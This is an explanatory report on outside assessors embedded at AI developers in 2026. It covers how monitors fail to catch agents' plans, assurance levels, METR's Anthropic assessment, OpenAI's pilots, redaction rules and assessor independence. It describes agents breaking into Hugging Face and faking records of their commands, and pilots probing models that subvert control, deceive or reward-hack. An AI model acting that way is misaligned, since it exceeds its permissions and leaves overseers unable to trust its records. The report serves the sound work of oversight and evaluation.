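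Next, the evaluator would check whether the monitors read everything that matters. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but no monitor read the models' reasoning during the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. An average over all traffic is a poor guide because a few hacking tests can be far more dangerous than millions of routine coding tasks.

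The evaluator could plant examples of dangerous plans to measure how often monitors recognise them. In METR's experiments, monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average without access to an agent's reasoning and 80% with it. The evaluator would also check how many past warnings reached a person and how quickly.

Suppose the evaluator concludes that the model writes down its plan 90% of the time, that monitors read 95% of the relevant activity, that they recognise 80% of the dangerous plans they read, and that someone acts in time on 90% of the warnings. If these chances are independent, the developer would stop about 62% of attempts (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9). It would have to withdraw any claim that it would detect subversion reliably, even though each figure is at least 80%. The true proportion might be lower, because a model trying to avoid detection would look for the weakest point.

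This result also affects the claim that the model never attempted subversion. Suppose the evaluator initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model had made one attempt. If the company had detected none, the chance would fall to about 9%. If the evaluator then discovered that monitors read only half of the relevant activity, the chance would rise to about 14%. Missing records also make a failure to detect attempts weaker evidence that there were none. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face incident was absent from the transcripts, so even a perfect search of those transcripts could have missed an attempt.

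Cotra's objection that such claims are too imprecise to check is partly right here, since the evaluator had to decide what "detect" meant before testing anything. The attempt was still useful because the developer would learn which of its precautions to improve first. Often the evaluator rejects a broad claim and supports a narrower one, such as that monitors catch most openly stated plans in ordinary coding work. OpenAI also thinks the most useful evaluation reports specify the claim the test was designed to examine.

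A developer that chooses its own claims could pick ones that are easy to defend, and one advantage of Apollo's fixed list is that it prevents this. A harder problem is that nobody makes a claim about a danger they haven't thought of. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to investigate more widely eventually, but an evaluator who spent all of its time on four claims would have no time to do so.

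### How much confidence an assessment supports

Two assessors can both report that a developer's monitors work, even if one read a company summary and the other spent months attacking the monitors. To help readers tell such reports apart, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system. The proposal describes this as the highest level reached in practice at the time and recommends it as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models. In the example, an auditor might test one of the monitors and accept the company's word about which agents it covers. Readers could be fairly confident that the monitor recognises the attacks the auditor tried, but not that the company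 as a whole is safe.

AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the organisation. The auditor would itself trace agents' traffic to see which monitors read it, and examine the company's security and how it makes decisions. The proposal recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Working inside the company doesn't guarantee this level of assurance. METR's pilot at Anthropic went much deeper than an ordinary test, but one person examining part of the monitoring for three weeks couldn't support a conclusion about the whole company.

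At AAL-3 and AAL-4 the auditor would accept even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 it could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Neither level was technically or organisationally feasible in January 2026. For example, to be certain that the company hadn't removed embarrassing transcripts, an auditor would need a way to know about every agent that had run, without relying on the company's own records.

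Even an honest company might give an auditor false records, because its models can falsify them. During the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to fake the record of the commands they were running, and METR and Redwood Research found such techniques in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. An auditor therefore has to consider deception by the models as well as by the people who supplied the logs.

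A higher level also doesn't make a conclusion last longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Slow-moving matters such as safety culture would get a thorough review at intervals, a new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would track systems that change constantly. If an auditor approved the monitors on Monday and the developer gave its agents a new tool on Thursday, the approval might need to lapse that day, however careful the audit had been.

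## What could assessors see and publish at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026?

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI reached with outside assessors in autumn 2026 differ, and some fall well short of what the heads of the two companies promised in September.

### What the companies promised

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in the essay that called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on September 12 by promising that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to NPR. Apollo Research understood the companies' commitments to cover training, evaluation and deployment.

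Both companies also made a weaker promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic summarises it, the pledge specifies no level of access, so a developer could keep it by letting an outside firm test finished models through an interface, which OpenAI had been doing since 2023.

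The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI presented its November programme as a way of meeting the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not the pledge.

"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, because employees can't see everything. An engineer at a large company may never have access to the model weights or the board's papers. But an engineer can message a colleague without asking permission, read what another team is arguing about, and hear by chance about a problem nobody has written down. Employee-like access ought to include some of that, because an assessor that sees only what it requests can't find out about things it didn't know to request.

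### METR's team at Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace and lets them use its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic does keep a contractual right to redact sensitive information from what they publish.

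Anthropic said it was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into that July. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability may be the hardest of the three to achieve, since other scientists can't rerun an analysis of data that only METR and Anthropic hold.

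Five days after the announcement, METR published a review written under older and much weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

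METR's next assessment had better terms and far deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. Assessors who spend eleven weeks with a company's internal data see much more that the company may want to cut than they would in a lightweight review of a single document. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a developer is, since a company could reduce it to zero by showing its assessors nothing.

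### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR published two documents about Anthropic on November 5. The longer one estimated how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. This matters for catastrophic risk because models that help build their successors could improve faster than anyone can test them or design safeguards.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could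 decline individual requests, but that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. It also reports that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as making a program pass a set of tests. Much research isn't well specified, because the hard part is often deciding which experiment to run next.

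The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

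Including models from every developer brought the estimate down to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Inside access affected the main estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could describe the trend as steady except for a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. The results of newer unreleased models make that description much less plausible. METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place unreleased and released models on the same timeline.

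The cause of the speed-up was harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

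In informal Slack polls, the company's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still wait just as long for the training run, and the experiment may fail.

### The warning threshold

In its second document, METR reviewed the discussion of automating research in Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement.

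METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated the speed-up itself from the private figures and got 1.97 using one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

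The public sentence may have been literally true, but a reader could have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. Only someone who had seen both versions could know how close to two the company's estimate was. METR needed permission to read a document and to publish what it found, but it didn't need to attack a model or run a new test.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. If the models had crossed the threshold in July and Anthropic believed they hadn't, the company would have lost some of the time the threshold was meant to give it.

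Ajeya Cotra of METR was less tentative. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that after reading her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to her to have been crossed already. Whether she or Anthropic is right depends partly on how acceleration is measured, and the results vary widely. Staff estimates of personal productivity gave 12, the index gave 1.9, and the index with everyone's models included gave 1.4. If a threshold doesn't specify the measure, the company can choose the one that suits it.

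METR had found simpler problems in the February report, in which Anthropic judged the same risk very low, partly based on a staff survey. In its May review, METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

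Anyone can follow an objection to a miscounted answer. METR's conclusions about acceleration in November were more important and much harder to check.

### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both November documents. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended significantly on it. In the review of the risk report, METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. In the longer assessment, it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

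Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. In his summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion but can't see the reasoning behind it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the assessment harder for outsiders to verify, but said that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research. METR recorded the company's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

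McCandlish's argument should appeal even to people who want AI development to slow down, because published methods for speeding up research could help every developer move faster. But it is especially damaging to an assessment of this kind, because the evidence about why Anthropic's research is accelerating, and what might stop it, is almost exactly what a competitor would like to know. Even a company applying this rule in good faith would remove the core of any report on acceleration. It would have much less to remove from a report on whether employees act on safety warnings.

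Readers can separate METR's claims by the evidence behind them. They can examine the benchmark trend, but the range of estimates goes down to 1.1, so the trend alone doesn't rule out that very little has changed. METR's broader judgement draws on private material, so readers have to decide how far to trust METR on that part.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. The reader believes METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. If METR reports a doubling, the reader's estimate should rise to about 63%. A more sceptical reader, who also starts at 30% but puts METR's chances of reporting a doubling at 60% and 40%, should move only to about 39%. Publishing the evidence would give both readers something to examine besides METR's reputation.

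Publishing the redacted evidence might also change the conclusion, because other scientists might notice something that METR and Anthropic missed. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Cotra had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgement. Six weeks later METR, her employer, had to ask readers to accept its judgement of evidence they could not see.

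Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should read the full report. They could then see the evidence without competitors seeing it, as long as nobody leaked it. Unlike METR, they would also have the power to act on it.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On September 22, OpenAI set out what it wanted from assessors in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that much of the document concerns safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it should state its assumptions and any remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewards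 deception. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication and the ability to request redactions.

The company announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject.

Apollo Research has the longest announced pilot. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them. In the first stage, they will get access to selected models, including unreleased ones and copies saved during training. They can also see relevant training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo plans two reports, one on whether training encourages subversion and another on evaluations, internal deployment, and whether OpenAI would detect subversive reasoning. Both will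 list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so the model may learn to cheat if cheating scores well. METR will search for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities and sample saved copies of the model, but in this phase it must stay within the one run. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's monitors. In an exercise that METR published in October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking those monitors and found several new vulnerabilities.

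Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Its staff will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce negotiated access to a handful of models and their unedited written reasoning, some of OpenAI's private tests, and many transcripts from earlier runs. It can also use some of its own tools and tests. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

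Goodfire will do a different kind of work, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It will study what happens inside models to monitor and debug training, and will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's help might well make OpenAI's models safer, but a service for the developer's engineers gives the public much less assurance than an assessment of those engineers' work.

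### Redaction and attestation at OpenAI

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls this "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It couldn't tell the public if it discovered that one of them was hiding its intentions. This is a large omission given that the Hugging Face incident involved models still under internal testing. Anthropic restricted METR less in this respect, letting it include unreleased models in its published trend.

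OpenAI's directors will learn more than the public. Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that process isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly.

The rules on conversations are stricter than those on documents. Apollo can't publish anything based on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

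Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. If Apollo can find the gap in the monitoring records, it doesn't need OpenAI's confirmation. But if the engineer says that a manager discouraged the team from reporting a warning, and that conversation left no record, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it. The rule therefore most restricts findings about how people behave, which tests of a model can't produce.

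There is a reasonable case for some rule of this kind, because an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and a published accusation would be hard to withdraw. An assessor could address this by showing the claim to the company and printing its reply, as journalists do. Attestation gives the company more than a right of reply, because any claim it doesn't confirm stays out of the report. OpenAI might refuse to confirm a statement because it is false, confidential or embarrassing, so readers would find it hard to draw conclusions from a refusal.

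The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the two OpenAI assessors that have described their terms in most detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people with access from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", according to Anthropic | Selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases |
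| Conversations with employees | About fifteen interviews for the November assessment | Pre-approved employees, with others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Not mentioned in the announced terms |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information, in the November documents | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
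| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered | How redactions and refused attestations affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

Anthropic gave assessors broader access than OpenAI did, but it also had very broad power to redact. The agreements with Apollo and Transluce describe OpenAI as "requesting" redactions, which could give assessors more freedom over what they publish. That depends on what happens when an assessor refuses a request, and OpenAI's pilots haven't yet produced a report that would show this.

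### Does this count as employee-like access?

Critics said it didn't, and one of the assessors agreed. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they might have seen staff discussing problems.

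Von Arx thought interviews were important because employees tell assessors what they are missing. Apollo's terms make this harder. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them, so a worried engineer who isn't on the list can't speak to them in confidence.

In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators with "employee-equivalent access", but in November it accepted narrower access and published the limits. That was probably the right choice for a first project, since the public would not have had Apollo's two reports if it had refused. But the temporary compromise could become the normal arrangement, and Apollo would be associated with it.

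In its defence, OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and help develop good practice. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Ahmad emphasised how sensitive the material already was, and said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing important safety claims.

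The first part of this defence is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, though some standards do exist, and Transluce will use one from the AI Evaluator Forum to document its working conditions. Security is also a legitimate concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. The risk of theft justifies vetting assessors and keeping their work on company equipment, but it is a weaker reason to control which employees they talk to, because those employees already know the secrets.

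Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but concluded that they didn't meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily and had chosen credible assessors and useful questions, and he hoped it would treat the programme as a step towards full access. The planned follow-up with Transluce will be an early test of whether it does, since OpenAI has already agreed that the follow-up should involve broader and deeper access.

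### The dismissed safety researchers

Between Altman's promise and the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to NPR, they later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face incident.

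After OpenAI announced the pilots, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI responded to the general criticism by saying that access would deepen over time.

NPR's November article doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, so it's unclear from the article whether they were related to outside evaluators. Korbak's account deserves some weight because he had seen from the inside how OpenAI dealt with investigators, though he had also just lost his job there. His criticism of the pilots is easier to assess than the dismissals because the published terms support much of it. Apollo and Transluce were each brought in to answer particular questions and given access suited to those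 questions.

The dismissals could affect the assessments whatever the reason for them. An employee considering telling Apollo about a problem now knows that three safety researchers have left involuntarily, and that one of them had worked closely with outsiders. If the employee isn't on the approved list, OpenAI will find out about the approach before any real conversation begins. Some people would decide to say nothing, leaving the assessor with nothing from them to report. OpenAI could reduce this effect by promising in writing not to punish anyone for answering an assessor's questions honestly.

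### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Before the September promises, Anthropic, OpenAI and two of their competitors, Google and Meta, took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. The assessment, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered February 16 to March 16. It concerned rogue deployment, in which agents run inside a company without its authorisation or control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted additional information important to its conclusions.

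This shows that competitors can take part in the same outside assessment without removing its main evidence, at least when it covers the control of agents rather than secrets about how to speed up research. But the assessment covered only one month, and four months after it ended, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer could take part every spring and still leave its agents unexamined for the rest of the year.

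xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has given METR access and free use of its models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Microsoft's name appears with those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on a list of companies with published safety frameworks that METR compiled in February 2025. Neither kind of cooperation amounts to embedding.

Some assessments don't need the developer's cooperation. METR was able to test models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen on its own in 2025 because both publish model weights that anyone can download. No contract limited what METR could write about the results. It could establish what the models were able to do, but not how the companies had trained them or what more powerful models the companies were already using.

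## Who should choose, pay and license the assessors?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose all the assessors they admitted in autumn 2026, and they can choose different ones next year, so an assessor that hopes to return has a reason to be lenient.

### How a developer can shop for leniency

Without anyone lying, a developer can get a favourable opinion by collecting several and using the best one. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and each of four assessors has a 10% chance of missing it. If the developer hires one of them at random, the report has a 10% chance of missing the fault. If it asks all four for a private first impression and then commissions a public report from one who found nothing, the chance rises to about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), assuming their mistakes are independent.

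If developers keep rehiring the assessors that cause the least trouble, lenient assessors will take work from strict ones, even if all of them are sincere. Gabriel Weil predicts in AI Frontiers that competition between certifiers would have this effect, and compares them with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities could choose which agency rated them, so agencies were under pressure to rate generously to win the work.

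Companies sometimes pay for honest tests of their own products. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical goods, and the public trusts its mark. Weil explains that the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it might burn, so buyers want a reliable mark. But a pandemic that a model helped to start could kill people who never bought anything from the developer, so customers put much less pressure on AI developers to hire a strict assessor.

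### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence about this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Many polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator licensed the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement on 473 plants.

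The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for the new arrangement. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant. Engineers then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these re-checks. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

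Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

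The plants with the new auditors also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits.

Duflo and her colleagues tested the changes as a package, so their experiment didn't measure how much each one contributed. A rough calculation suggests why each might help. Suppose an assessor makes $3 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. The harsh report would then cost the assessor $1.2 million in expected profit. A soft report would cost it $20 million in lost reputation if discovered, but with a 2% chance of discovery the expected cost is only $400,000, so the soft report is more profitable. If a central body assigned and paid the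 assessor, a harsh report would cost it nothing. If re-checks caught a quarter of soft reports, the expected cost of writing one would rise to $5 million.

AI assessors could copy some parts of this arrangement more easily than others. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the two numbers. A second AI assessor could likewise repeat a virology test or recount the agents that a company's monitors cover. But assessors often have to judge whether a company's models might escape its control, and Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring that. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to game the alignment benchmarks. So if two teams disagreed about the same evidence, nobody could be sure that the more reassuring team was being lenient.

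Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable assessors. Any competent engineer can measure soot, but a group that studies biological weapons can't take over an investigation of whether a model schemes against its developer.

### The Forum's five conditions

On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on embedded evaluators. The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, including METR and Transluce. The letter sets out five minimum conditions, and none of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI clearly meets all five.

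| Condition | What it requires | Arrangements in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership by a developer, no other significant business with it, no pay that depends on the findings, and full editorial control | METR takes no payment from the leading developers, but Accenture has a large business partnership with Anthropic |
| Different viewpoints | Several assessors with different expertise, who can disagree in public | Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and OpenAI announced four assessors |
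| Transparency | Public methods, terms and findings, with redaction limited in time and to a few critical interests | Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November documents, and Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation | Protection from lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report | Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
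| Access | The access of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff | Anthropic describes METR's access as "employee-like", while OpenAI approves the list of employees Apollo can speak to |

The companies come closest to meeting the second condition. They intentionally fall furthest short of the third. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, but two months later their organisation accepted a pilot on narrower terms. Assessors who know which terms they want can still have little power to get them when the developer can invite someone else.

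Accenture is the clearest test of the first condition. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. If Anthropic's $1 billion all went to Accenture in fees, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. An advantage of using a very large firm is that it could lose this work with little effect on its finances, whereas a small assessor might have to close.

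The trouble is Accenture's other business with Anthropic. The two companies had already created the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps Accenture's clients adopt Claude. According to Anthropic, this made Anthropic one of Accenture's select strategic partners. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude's safeguards were poor, its consultants would have to explain the report to clients they had advised to use Claude. The Forum's letter rules out assessors with "other significant commercial business" with the developer, and this partnership almost certainly counts.

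Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic financially, but operational dependence is harder to rule out because Accenture uses Claude Code more than any other company does.

Accounting had the same conflict of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a strict audit would have put both at risk. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards and inspects the auditors' work.

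AI has no equivalent board. The nearest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, a set of terms for independent evaluations that METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. A board could already enforce rules about who pays assessors and what they can see and publish. But it would struggle to set a standard for how assessors judge the risk until researchers agree on how to measure it.

### Assessors and effective altruism

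Some critics object to the non-profit assessors too, citing effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort. Many of its members see AI as a threat to humanity, and its donors have paid for much of the early work on AI safety.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections between AI companies, these donors and the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman finds that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities set up organisations which call themselves independent evaluators, and that staff move freely between all of them. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, had been a policy adviser at OpenAI and run the AI programme of an effective altruist charity. He accepts that a few members don't fit the pattern.

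Gyges makes a similar case against METR. Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of work on AI, gets most of its money from Anthropic investors. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR grew out of an organisation that Coefficient had funded, and it received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. METR also accepts free use of the companies' models, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars.

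The most specific charge, reported by Curi, is that one of the lead outside investigators in the Hugging Face case is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished, and that METR takes no money from the leading developers. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to testing their models.

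The point about timing is a reasonable defence of that investigation, but not of METR's later work at OpenAI, for which the obvious precaution would be to keep anyone with a close family tie to the company off the team. The reply that the field is small explains why the ties exist but doesn't make them harmless. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether an outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if the details were published in full. He thinks most people would if the companies were BP and Shell and the assessors' money came from charities that oil investors had set up.

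Critics disagree about which way assessors would be biased. An assessor might be too lenient with Anthropic if its donors own shares in the company, or too alarmed about AI in general if its staff expect it to cause a catastrophe. These biases wouldn't necessarily cancel out, since an assessor could exaggerate the danger from the industry and still treat one company as the responsible exception. METR's record is some evidence against a bias in Anthropic's favor, because METR told Anthropic that the argument in the company's February risk report was inadequate, and later that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold.

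Replacing these organisations with ordinary businesses would mostly exchange one conflict of interest for another. METR has friends at Anthropic but no sales to protect there. Accenture has no particular connection with effective altruism, but it does have sales to protect. If both examined the same question and published separately, their agreement would be more convincing than either report alone, and any disagreement would help readers identify what needs closer examination.

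### Five designs

The table compares five ways to organise the work. No country has adopted any of the last four in full for AI.

| Design | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | What a lenient assessor stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contracts | The developer | The developer or donors | Its reputation |
| Competing licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Its licence |
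| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer's business, since the insurer pays for the mistake |
| Supervised self-regulator | An industry body | All developers, through fees | Its work for the whole industry |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The confidence of legislators and the public |

**Voluntary contracts** already exist. They let assessors learn how to work inside a developer before legislators write their methods into law, and a company may be more open with people it has invited. But the companies that most need assessment have the least reason to ask for it.

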